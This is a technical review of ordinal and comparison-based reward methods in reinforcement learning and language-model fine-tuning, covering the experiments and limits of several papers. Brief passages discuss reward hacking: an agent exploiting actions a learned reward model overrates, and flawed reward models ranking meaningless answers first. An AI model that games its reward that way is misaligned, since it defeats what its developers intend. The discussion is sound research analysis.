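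These references don't add up to one objective. Take the policies N, N′ and N″ from Weng's five-level example, where N beats N′, N′ beats N″ and N″ beats N. Suppose the agent can take one of them right away or go on to a second state that offers the other two. Leaving aside the reward for the first step, ordinal Q-learning gives these results:

| Offered in the first state | Offered in the second state | Choice in the second state | Final choice |
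|---|---|---|---|
| N″ | N or N′ | N | N″ |
| N | N′ or N″ | N′ | N |
| N′ | N or N″ | N″ | N′ |

Every row has the same three plans and the same ranking of reward levels, but each plan wins once, depending on where the agent encounters it. No fixed reward numbers could produce all three choices, because one plan would have at least as high a value as the others in every row.

Zap and colleagues argue that ordinal rewards simplify the problem of reward hacking. They write that when rewards have no specific numbers, an agent can exploit them only if the designer got the order wrong, and that an order is easier to correct than a set of numbers.

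The argument works in some cases. Suppose the levels, from worst to best, are "no progress", "progress" and "goal". The agent can either make progress for nine steps and reach the goal on the tenth, which ends the episode, or go in circles and collect "progress" forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and "no progress" worth 0, a numeric agent goes to the goal only if the goal is worth more than ten times as much as a step of progress. The ordinal agent always goes to the goal, because that route yields 94% "progress" and 6% "goal", which beats 100% "progress".

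If the first two steps of the route instead lead around an obstacle and count as "no progress", the route yields 29% "no progress", 65% "progress" and 6% "goal". The circle wins 29% of the comparisons and loses 6%, so the ordinal agent circles forever, although its designer ranked the three levels correctly. The designer could solve the problem with numeric rewards by making the goal worth more than about 15 steps of progress, but with ordinal rewards has to redefine the levels.

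### Ordinal tree search

The same group applied the idea to Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that AlphaGo and many other game-playing programs use. The program simulates possible games from the current position and stores the results in a tree. At each node, it scores each action by its average result, plus a bonus if it has rarely tried that action. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace the average with the action's chance of beating the other actions at that node. As in ordinal Q-learning, each node has its own reference, and they point out that scores therefore don't show which of two actions at different nodes is better.

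Their motivation was that programs using averages can be too cautious. In a platform game, jumping over a gap usually brings the player closer to the goal but sometimes kills the player. A few simulated deaths can pull the average for jumping below that for standing still, and the program then stands still forever. A program that instead counts how often one action turns out better than the other will jump as long as jumping turns out better more than half the time.

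The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. If one action has led to results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25, the first has the higher average but loses two thirds of its comparisons with the second. Joppen and Fürnkranz say that the right rule depends on the problem.

They tested the method on seven simple video games with four limits on the number of simulated moves, and ranked the programs by their results in each of these 28 settings. The ordinal program had an average rank of 1.9, compared with 3.1 for ordinary tree search. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021), an extended version, reports ranks of 1.6 and 2.5 respectively among a smaller set of programs.

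Most of the advantage came from higher scores in games that both programs nearly always won. For example, with the largest number of simulated moves, both won all 40 games of Whackamole, but the ordinal program scored 72.5 on average and the ordinary one 44.4. Results were mixed in the riskier games. With the same number of simulated moves, the ordinal program won 35 games of Chase and the ordinary program won 32, but in Boulderchase the ordinal program won 25 and the ordinary program won 30.

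The ordinary program's results also depended on the numbers the researchers chose. They placed lost games in the lowest third of a scale from 0 to 1, unfinished games in the middle third and won games in the highest third, and they acknowledge that other numbers would probably improve its results. So the experiment shows that using the order alone can work better than using one plausible set of numbers, but not that it works better than using well-chosen numbers.

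The ordinal program also takes longer per simulation, since updating a win rate took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average. The update time grows with the number of distinct reward levels, and if the rewards contain random noise, almost every reward is its own level. In *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz, 2019), the program therefore groups neighbouring levels into buckets of roughly equal size and adds buckets as it collects more results. This grouping makes the method practical with noisy rewards but erases small differences that the designer may have ranked on purpose.

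### Deaths in the treatment example

Researchers developed both ordinal Q-learning and ordinal tree search because they were dissatisfied with trade-offs between good and bad outcomes. Zap and colleagues give the example of a medical system for which no number of cured patients should make up for a dead one. But counting how often one outcome beats another doesn't prevent this trade-off. Joppen and Fürnkranz concede in their 2021 paper that a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 49% ranks above no treatment under their rule, because the treated patient is better off in most comparisons.

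They confirmed the problem in a simulation with four options. The first treatment restores full health in 80% of cases and kills the patient in the other 20%, and the second does the reverse. Doing nothing leaves well-being at 0.6 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1, and a mild treatment raises it to 0.7. Each program treats 500 patients and learns from the results. The table shows averages over 20 runs, at the exploration setting that produced the highest well-being under the first two rules.

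| Rule | Deaths | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 80 | 0.780 |
| Highest win rate | 84 | 0.784 |
| Fewest deaths, then highest win rate | 5 | 0.699 |

Their solution, the rule in the last row, first compares the options only by death rate and discards those that do significantly worse. It then compares the remaining options by win rate. This is a version of the worst-first lexicographic rule, with a statistical test that decides when two death rates count as equal. Besides ranking the outcomes, the designer now has to specify which levels take priority and how strict the test should be.

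### Learning from comparisons between runs

In all these methods, the agent receives a reward level for each step or each finished game. In the preprint *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) instead trains agents that are told only which of two runs went better from a given step onwards.

Yu builds on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the ordinary version, an action becomes more probable in proportion to its reward-to-go, the discounted total reward from that step to the end of the run. In Yu's version, the agent makes eight runs from the same starting state. At each time step, a judge compares the rest of each run with the rest of every other run still in progress. The credit for an action is proportional to the number of comparisons its run wins minus the number it loses.

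Suppose four runs are still in progress, with rewards-to-go of 5, 3, 3 and −100. The first beats the other three and gets a credit of 3. The two middle runs each win once, lose once and tie once, for a credit of 0. The last run gets −3, and would still get −3 if its reward-to-go were 2.

Yu proves that, on average, this update is the ordinary policy gradient with two changes. The win rate against the runs still in progress replaces the reward-to-go, and each time step is weighted by the chance that an opponent is still running. A run that outlasts the others therefore gets no credit for its last steps, when no other runs are left to compare it with. In a check on five small random MDPs, the formula matched simulated updates to within about two standard errors. Without the weight, it was off by at least 14 standard errors.

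In Weng's terms, the reference point is the current policy as seen from one time step, with ties counted as half a win, so it improves as the agent improves. When the environment is deterministic and each action leads to a single fixed outcome, the update ranks actions by their true value, and an agent that strays slightly from the optimal policy returns to it. Randomness in the agent's later choices can cause errors in this ranking. In 300 random deterministic MDPs with fully random policies, the update ranked 2.1% of action pairs in the wrong order.

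Another problem is that two runs may be in very different states when the judge compares them. If one lander is already hovering over the pad at step 50 and another is tumbling, the first wins the comparison no matter what it does next. Yu corrects for this by training a critic, a second network that uses the same comparisons to estimate how good a state is. The agent then gives an action credit only for doing better than the critic's estimate.

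The method doesn't need magnitudes for whole runs, because changing the totals while preserving their order leaves every comparison the same. But changing the rewards for single steps can change which run is better, even if the order of those rewards is preserved. Suppose one run has step rewards of 3 and 0 and another has 2 and 2. Without discounting, the second has the higher total, 4 to 3. Squaring each reward preserves the order of the levels but makes the totals 9 and 8, so the first run wins. A judge who compares whole runs must therefore already have a view on how many middling steps make up for a bad one. Weng's designer expresses this view through the reference point, while Yu's judge does so in every answer.

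### Rare large losses

Yu warns that comparisons alone give too little weight to rare large losses. In one example, an action yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Its average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which is worse than a sure 0, but it beats the sure 0 in 90% of comparisons.

Working out the credits shows how the agent ends up with the gamble. Let q be the probability that the current policy gambles. The average credit per opponent is then

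gamble: 0.8 × (1 − q)

sure 0: −0.8 × q

The gamble is ahead by 0.8 whatever q is, so every update makes it more probable until the agent always chooses it. These formulas don't include the size of the loss, so a loss of 20,000 would lead to the same policy.

In a simulation, an agent chose between five options, one of which won 90% of comparisons but did not have the highest average reward. The agent never found the option that did in 20 attempts when trained on comparisons, but found it every time when trained on unchanged numeric rewards. It also failed all 20 times when trained on numeric rewards with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training that divides each run's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no run can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, so this division also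 hides the size of a rare disaster, even if the designer's rewards included it.

An agent with a fixed reference point can reject the gamble. If the reference yields 0 in 95% of cases and 1 in the other 5%, and ties count as wins, the induced rewards for −20, 0 and 1 are 0, 0.95 and 1. The agent then prefers the sure 0, which scores 0.95, to the gamble, which scores 0.9. Yu's agent lacks this protection because its reference is always its own current behaviour and it counts ties as half a win.

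### Results against numeric rewards

Yu tested the method on six standard control tasks, with ten training runs for each main claim, and wrote down the statistical tests and decision rules in advance. The table gives the final returns on three of the tasks. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad, and in Hopper and HalfCheetah, simulated bodies have to move forward quickly. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm that learns from numeric rewards with a critic.

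| Training signal | LunarLander | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 262 | 1,881 | 1,481 |
| Comparisons with critic | 258 | 2,114 | 2,196 |
| Numeric rewards, GRPO | 252 | 1,914 | 1,622 |
| Numeric rewards, PPO | 235 | 1,761 | 4,488 |
| Reward model learned from comparisons, PPO | 205 | 1,827 | 2,371 |

On LunarLander, training on comparisons worked significantly better than PPO, even when both ran for 3 million steps. On HalfCheetah, PPO reached about three times the return of plain comparisons and twice that of comparisons with a critic. Losing the reward magnitudes probably explains little of this gap, because GRPO used the numeric rewards and hardly did better than comparisons. PPO's main advantage over both is its critic, which learns from the numeric rewards how good each state is.

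None of the differences between comparisons and GRPO was statistically significant, but returns varied so much between training runs that Yu could establish equivalence, within a margin of 10%, only on LunarLander.

The reward model in the last row of the table did about as well as direct comparison overall but significantly worse on LunarLander. The fitted rewards reproduced only about 70% of the comparisons on LunarLander, but nearly all of them on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Yu therefore recommends checking what share of the comparisons a reward model reproduces before relying on it.

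A learned model can also introduce new errors for the agent to exploit. In one variant, Yu let a model trained on the comparisons supply all the credit. The agent learned fastest of all for about 1.2 million steps and then steadily got worse, while the model's accuracy on pairs of runs stayed the same. The policy had found actions that the model overrated, even though the labels were correct.

In an early test with three training runs, agents trained on comparisons also seemed the least sensitive to their learning settings. With ten runs, this held on LunarLander but not on Acrobot, where PPO was less sensitive, and Yu withdrew the claim.

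### Wrong labels and the number of comparisons

Some errors in comparing runs do little harm. If a judge tends to favour whichever run comes first, randomising the order cancels out this bias over many comparisons. A judge who guesses when two runs are nearly equal adds noise but no bias. On LunarLander, returns stayed at 250 or above with either kind of error.

Errors in clear cases do more harm. If a judge is wrong 25% of the time, however much the runs differ, half of the original signal remains (75% correct minus 25% wrong). The average update still has the right direction, but the noise is large in comparison, and the return on LunarLander fell from 262 to 70. With the critic, it stayed at 259. The critic protected less reliably against errors on Acrobot, where the version with the critic also did worse when the judge favoured the first run.

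The method can require up to 7 million comparisons for 2 million steps of experience, because each group of eight runs forms 28 pairs at every step. Yu found that comparing all pairs only at every tenth step, which takes about 10% of the labels, left the returns almost unchanged for the version without a critic. The version with a critic kept only 77% of its return on HalfCheetah. The reduced schedule still needs up to 25,000 rankings of eight runs each, which a program can provide but would be impractical for a person.

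### Judges that score or compare

Since people can't supply so many labels, Yu tried language models as judges. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, read descriptions of LunarLander runs. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared two descriptions, or ranked a group. Yu checked how often their answers agreed with the numeric return. Guessing would agree 50% of the time.

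| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Both judges did better when they compared runs than when they scored them. About half of the pairs received equal scores. Flash gave 0 to 274 of the 2,046 descriptions and 9 to another 731. Ties count as half correct here, so when Flash's scores did differ, they ranked the runs correctly only about 61% of the time.

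The judges' accuracy was about 65%, but some of the errors counted against them were faults in the numeric return. Both judges always ranked a crash below a safe ending when they ranked whole groups. They mostly disagreed with the return about landers that had come to rest and landers that had run out of time. In 76% of these timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions specified a gentle landing, so it was reasonable for them to treat such a run as a success.

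### A requirement missing from the written reward

To test training as well as labelling, Yu added a requirement to LunarLander that the craft finish on the left half of the pad. The task's written reward does not include this requirement. Yu gave it to Flash-Lite in plain language, and Flash-Lite ranked the runs every 20 steps.

Before training, the judge had picked the correct side in 98% of test pairs, but in the first attempt every agent crashed in every episode. An untrained lander almost always crashes, so the judge mostly had to decide which of two crashes was better, and its descriptions didn't mention speed or whether the legs had touched the ground. Yu added these details and trained five new agents. The table compares them with agents trained on numeric rewards and agents trained on perfect comparisons, which came from a numeric objective that included the requirement.

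| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Safe endings on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward, PPO | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Full objective, PPO | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Perfect comparisons every 20 steps | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Language-model judge, improved descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

All five agents learned to stay on the left, which no agent could have learned from the written reward. But they landed in only 27% of episodes and ran out of time in 43%. If landings split between left and right in the same proportion as all safe endings, the judge's agents landed on the left in about 27% of episodes. The agents trained on the written reward did so in about 42%, because they landed more often and about half of their landings happened to be on the left.

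The judge still had difficulty with crashes. When two crashes were nearly equally bad by the full objective, it chose correctly only 53% of the time. The target, set in advance, was 80% landings, and Yu stopped after five agents because they missed it.

### Labels from numeric returns

Except in the language model experiments, all of Yu's labels came from numeric returns. Each task already had a reward function, and a program used it to decide which run was better. Yu acknowledges that these tests show only that the algorithm can work without magnitudes, not that it works where nobody can write a reward function.

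These labels are also unusually complete and consistent, since every comparison has an answer, the preferences never form a cycle, and later steps are discounted exactly as the agent discounts them. A person comparing two half-finished runs may have no opinion, or may be influenced by what happened before the comparison began. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from the same state eight times, which a robot in hostile terrain doesn't have.

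In independent work with the same main limitation, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (*SP3O*, 2026) train agents on comparisons between short segments of runs, which are easier to judge than whole runs and needn't begin in the same state. They assume that an evaluator adds up the rewards in a segment and estimates how well the agent will do afterwards. Shorter segments provide more comparisons for the same amount of viewing, but each comparison depends more on this estimate. In their tests on HalfCheetah, the best segment length grew with the amount the evaluator could view.

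SP3O, however, learns from more than order. In the control experiments, a simulated evaluator answered each question 50 times, choosing at random with probabilities based on the numeric rewards. The algorithm then estimated the size of the difference between the two segments from the proportion of answers favouring each. If 35 of 50 answers favour the first segment, the estimated difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Repeated answers can therefore recover the magnitudes, as long as people make more mistakes on close comparisons exactly as the model assumes.

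On three simulated bodies, SP3O with a suitable segment length did better in the longest runs than three other methods that learn from preferences. Assmus and colleagues did not include an agent trained on numeric rewards, so the comparison doesn't measure what an agent loses without them. They also note that the method needs many answers throughout training. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, training one agent in their set-up takes about 11 million answers.

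## Reference policies in the training of language models

Developers of language models usually have a reference policy because they start from a model that already follows instructions. They score its answers with a reward model and train it to earn higher scores while keeping it close to the starting model. Several recent methods also use the starting model as the standard that new answers have to beat.

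A language model writes an answer piece by piece, so its state is the text so far. Text generation is therefore a tree-shaped environment like those described earlier, where a reference point can be compared with whole answers instead of single steps.

### Quantile rewards

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace an answer's score with its position among a reference model's answers to the same prompt. The quantile reward of an answer is

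the probability that a reference answer to the same prompt scores no higher.

If five reference answers score 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 7.0 and 7.2, a new answer that scores 2.5 has a quantile reward of 0.6, and so would one that scores 6.9. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves all quantile rewards unchanged.

This is the induced reward from Weng's 2012 formula, with the reference model's answers as the reference point and ties counted as wins. Matrenok and colleagues don't draw this connection. They wanted a reward whose distribution they knew in advance, because that solves a problem in training.

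The usual training objective is the average reward minus τ × KL(policy, reference model), where τ again sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best policy has a known form. It gives each answer the probability

reference probability × exp(reward/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find Z, the developer has to average exp(reward/τ) over the reference model's answers, and a few rare answers with very high rewards dominate this average. For normally distributed rewards and τ = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

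Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers, avoids the problem because both answers in a pair share the same Z, which cancels out. However, the model learns only which answer is better, so training can make one of them less likely even if both are better than what the model would normally write.

With quantile rewards, Z can be calculated exactly. Ten reference answers with different scores have quantile rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, whatever the scores are. With many answers and no ties, the reference model's quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so

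Z = τ × (exp(1/τ) − 1).

At τ = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The optimal policy makes the best answers 10 times as probable as they were under the reference model, and median answers about one-fifteenth as probable. Answers with a quantile reward of 0.77 keep the same probability. On average, the policy's answers would match or beat the reference model's about 90% of the time.

The algorithm has three steps:

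1. Before training, sample reference answers to each prompt and score them.
2. Score each training answer and compute the share of reference answers that score no higher.
3. Adjust the model so that τ × ln(model's probability / reference probability) comes close to the quantile reward minus τ × ln Z, by minimizing the squared difference.

The training answers can come from the reference model, a stronger model or people. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt. With only one, the estimated quantile reward is either 0 or 1. Using more reference answers steadily improved the results when the training answers came from the reference model, but made little difference when the training answers came from a stronger model.

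The even spread holds only if ties are rare, and Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate constant for rewards with few possible values. With such rewards, the treatment of ties also determines how much more a correct answer gets than a wrong one. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, a wrong answer matches or beats 99% of the model's attempts and gets 0.99, while a correct one gets 1. The difference is only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a problem that the reference model solves half the time. If ties counted as half a win, the difference would be 0.5 for both problems.

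### Chat and coding results

On LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of test cases a program passes, quantile rewards raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%. REBEL learns from the difference between two scores, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for answer length.

For chat, the researchers trained two models on two datasets and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. The table gives the length-corrected win rates in per cent.

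| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile rewards | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |

The advantage is clear for Llama and small or absent for Mistral. Without the length correction, DPO did slightly better than quantile rewards in both Mistral settings.

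These results provide little evidence about whether discarding reward magnitudes helps. DPO and SimPO discard them too, since they use only which answer in a pair scored higher. REBEL is the only method in the table that keeps them, and it did worse than quantile rewards throughout, but it also differs in other ways.

Matrenok and colleagues also found that DPO and SimPO taught Llama to favour long answers, while quantile rewards and REBEL hardly did. They suspect that the reward model's scores, which its developers had corrected for length, lose this correction when converted into preferences. That explanation is doubtful for quantile rewards, because the best quantile-reward model on the dataset where they found this used a single reference answer per prompt, so its training signal was also only a win or a loss.

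Quantile rewards become less informative as the model improves, because nearly all its answers eventually beat the reference. Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing the reference model from time to time. In Weng's five-level example, a designer who did this ended up in a cycle. With quantile rewards, a cycle cannot occur if the scores stay the same and each round reaches its exact optimum. Each round then multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that never falls as the score rises, so the new policy stochastically dominates the old one.

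A developer can get a similar policy without training by sampling n answers and returning the one with the highest score. This best-of-n sampling also uses only the order of the scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the rewards from best-of-n sampling stochastically dominate those of the reference model. The optimal policy for quantile rewards approximates best-of-n sampling with n = 1/τ + 1, which is 11 for τ = 0.1.

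### Win rate against a fixed model

Other researchers start from the win rate itself. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its objective as

average probability that the policy's answer beats an answer from μ − τ × KL(policy, reference model),

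where μ is a fixed policy. If μ is the reference model, the reward for an answer is, in the notation of *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), its average probability of beating a draw from that model.

IPO's reward has the form of an induced reward, but it can contain more information than the order of the answers, because it depends on how often people disagree. If 90% of people prefer one answer to the reference answer and 60% prefer a second answer to the reference, IPO gives the two answers rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. Weng's formula would give both a reward of 1, because both rank above the reference.

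Azar and colleagues were partly responding to a weakness of DPO, which can drift towards giving the same answer every time. If one answer wins every recorded comparison, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite difference in reward, and a penalty of fixed strength cannot keep the model close to the reference policy. Their method replaces the reward with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its effect.

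The policy that supplies the opposing answers can differ from the one in the penalty. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the two roles. When preferences are cyclic, the choice of opponent can decide which answer ranks first, just as each policy in the five-level example made a different policy look best. Self-play methods avoid this choice by using the model as its own opponent.

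Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of reward in *InfAlign* but count ties as half a win. They call this the calibrated reward. As in Weng's model, its average over a policy's answers is the policy's win rate against the reference.

They are mainly interested in uses of a model that involve more than one answer at a time. For instance, an attacker may make the same forbidden request many times and keep the worst answer. Suppose one model's answers are always better than 60% of the reference model's answers. A second model's answers are better than 90% of them in 80% of cases, and better than only 10% in the rest. On single answers, the second model has the higher win rate, 74% against 60%. But if the attacker keeps the worst of four answers from each model, including the reference model, the first model wins 97% of comparisons and the second only 61%.

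Balashankar and colleagues prove that a suitable transformation of the reward always exists for such cases. Training then depends again on the distances between quantiles, but these now come from how people will use the model rather than from a designer's guess. In their experiments on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization, training with the transformed reward improved win rates under best-of-n or worst-of-n selection by up to 3–8%.

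*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also evaluates policies by win rate, in a setting where the average numerical reward is less meaningful. It compares policies with the reference model, but could in principle use any distribution of answers, a choice that Weng also leaves to the designer.

### Ranking answers within a group

A method can do without a separate reference model by comparing the current model's answers with one another. GRPO, the method from Yu's experiments, standardizes the scores within a group of answers to the same prompt. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) keep only the ranking. The best answer in a group gets a credit of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. Their reason is that a reward model trained on people's comparisons learns which answer is better, but the size of the difference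 in its scores is often unreliable.

Four answers show how the two methods differ:

| Score | Credit in GRPO | Credit in GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.67 |
| 0.10 | −1.73 | −2 |

GRPO makes the third answer more probable, while GOPO makes it less probable. GOPO helps the model choose between good answers if the differences among the top three are real, but it amplifies noise if they are not.

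In GOPO, the credit for a whole answer is Yu's measure, wins minus losses, multiplied by a scale factor, so the reference is again the current policy.

Choi and colleagues used GOPO and GRPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarize posts, chat and follow instructions. GPT-5 compared the two methods' answers at equal numbers of training steps. For the largest model, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on summaries and between 46% and 59% on chat. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps.

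Part of this speed may come from larger gradients rather than from ignoring magnitudes. Evenly spaced credits from −2 to 2 vary more than standardized scores, which makes the random part of the squared gradient about 1.7 times as large for groups of eight. Choi and colleagues link the larger gradients to the faster training. Larger updates might have sped up GRPO as well.

### Reward models for graded comparisons

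All these methods need something that ranks the answers. Most reward models learn only from which of two answers people prefer, but annotators often also grade how much better it is on an ordinal scale, with grades such as "slightly better" or "significantly better".

Developers have mostly turned the grades into numbers by hand. For Llama 2, they tried requiring the better answer's reward to exceed the other's by 3, 2, 1 or 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest. For HelpSteer2, they multiplied the training loss by 3, 2 or 1. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can justify these numbers and that developers must choose new ones whenever the grades change.

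In ordinal regression, the model learns the boundaries between grades together with the rewards. Suppose the boundaries lie at reward differences of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's. The probability that an annotator's grade for the higher-reward answer falls below a boundary b is σ(b − 1), where σ is the logistic function. This gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "slightly better", 20% of "equal", 13% of "slightly worse" and 5% of "much worse". Training adjusts the rewards and boundaries to maximize the probability of the observed grades.

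A second version of the method assumes no probabilities and adds a penalty for each boundary that the difference falls on the wrong side of. Across tests of chat, reasoning and safety, the two versions matched or beat the hand-set numbers. They predicted the annotator's grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

Ordinal regression produces a numeric reward, so it uses order to recover magnitudes instead of avoiding them. The gaps between rewards depend partly on the assumed logistic noise, and the data may not determine the rewards' overall scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can sort all the training examples correctly, the best fit pushes rewards and boundaries towards infinity, so training needs an added penalty to keep them finite.

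### Splitting scores into thresholds

When a language model acts as the judge, it often scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) split this score into yes-or-no questions about whether the answer reaches level 2, level 3, and so on. The probability of a "yes" is G_i, the share of rewards at level r_i or better, which was used earlier to define stochastic dominance. ODRPO standardizes the yes-or-no results for each question separately and adds them up, giving more weight to questions that divide the group evenly.

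The purpose is to limit the damage from a single wrong score. Suppose two of eight answers score 8, five score 7 and one scores 1 by mistake. In GRPO, the gap between 7 and 1 counts six times as much as the gap between 8 and 7. If each question is standardized with equal weights, the larger gap counts 7.9 times as much, because six of the questions separate the same answer from the rest. Using the unequal weights instead reduces the ratio to 3.7, or to 2.0 in a version that also gives less weight to levels below the group's median.

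In tests with two models and two underlying training methods, the second version raised the average over three benchmarks by 1.5% to 3.3%. These gains are modest, and in one setting the score for following instructions fell.

Each question depends only on the order of the levels, but the sum also depends on their spacing, because the objective that Patel and colleagues derive multiplies each threshold's contribution by the distance between neighbouring levels. With scores from 1 to 10, neighbouring levels are always 1 apart, so a developer who splits one level into two gives that part of the scale more influence.

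*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to continuous rewards between 0 and 1. It uses the fact that the average reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold drawn uniformly at random from that range, which is Castagnoli and Li Calzi's identity with a uniform benchmark. Its method, TailRL, instead maximizes the logarithm of the probability of exceeding each threshold, averaged over all thresholds. An improvement at a threshold that the model exceeds 1% of the time then counts 50 times as much as an equal improvement at one it exceeds half the time.

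This is useful when a developer plans to draw many answers and keep the best. In maze navigation, TailRL learned from starting policies that succeeded only 0.01% of the time, where methods that maximize the average reward failed. But TailRL's objective expresses a different preference, which no reference point can represent. In the two-state example, policy A never yields "big", so it has zero probability of exceeding the highest thresholds and its score is minus infinity, however close "small" is to "big".

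Spacing still matters for policies that do reach every threshold. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight is equivalent to stretching the reward scale. They weight all thresholds equally and let each task's developer choose the scale.

### Adding up results across prompts

Quantile rewards and group ranks remove the need for score magnitudes within a single prompt, but a developer trains on thousands of prompts and has to add up the results.

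Suppose the reference model's answers to one prompt are all fine and differ only in style, while half of its answers to another prompt recommend a harmful dose of a medicine. Moving from the median to the 90th percentile of the reference model's answers raises the quantile reward by 0.4 for either prompt. If training can improve the answer to only one of them, a nicer style therefore raises the objective as much as a safe dose does.

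Raw scores from a reward model are an imperfect alternative. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes none of the comparisons the model learned from, so the level of the scores means little across prompts. The differences between scores carry some information about how much is at stake, which quantile rewards discard. A developer who wants the medical prompt to count more has to give it a higher weight, which cannot be derived from the ranking.

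Using a separate reference for each prompt at least avoids the contradictions of ordinal Q-learning, where each state had its own reference. The model doesn't choose which prompt it receives, so it never has to trade a better answer to one prompt against the chance of getting another prompt. In a long conversation it may have to, because each answer influences what the user writes next.

The numerical values of the rewards also matter, because quantile rewards, their squares and their logarithms all rank answers in the same order but lead to different optimal policies at a given τ. Matrenok and colleagues show that for a broad class of transformations this difference disappears once τ is small enough. In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the choice of transformation can still matter. The logarithm belongs to this class, but it did slightly worse in their early tests.

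### Errors in the ranking

An ordinal method protects against errors in the distances between scores, but not against errors in their order. If a flaw in the reward model gives a meaningless answer a score of 1,000, the answer's quantile reward is 1, no more than that of the best ordinary answer. This limits how much the language model can gain from the flaw, and Balashankar and colleagues found that calibration reduced reward hacking. But the meaningless answer still ranks first, so training continues to make it more probable.

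The order of the answers is often unstable as well. Patel and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters score eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts in 16 separate rounds. The median agreement between the 16 rankings was 0.614 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), while they consider at least 0.9 necessary for stable training. In extreme cases, the same answer got a 2 in one round and a 10 in another. Taking the most frequent of several scores reduces such errors but requires judging each answer several times.

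Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Mroueh distinguishes the reward a developer can measure from the true reward, which people care about, and proves that errors in the measured reward reduce the guaranteed improvement in the true one. Earlier experiments he cites showed that the true reward can fall as a model moves further from its starting point, even while the measured reward keeps rising. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves, and the developer sets its strength with a number, τ.
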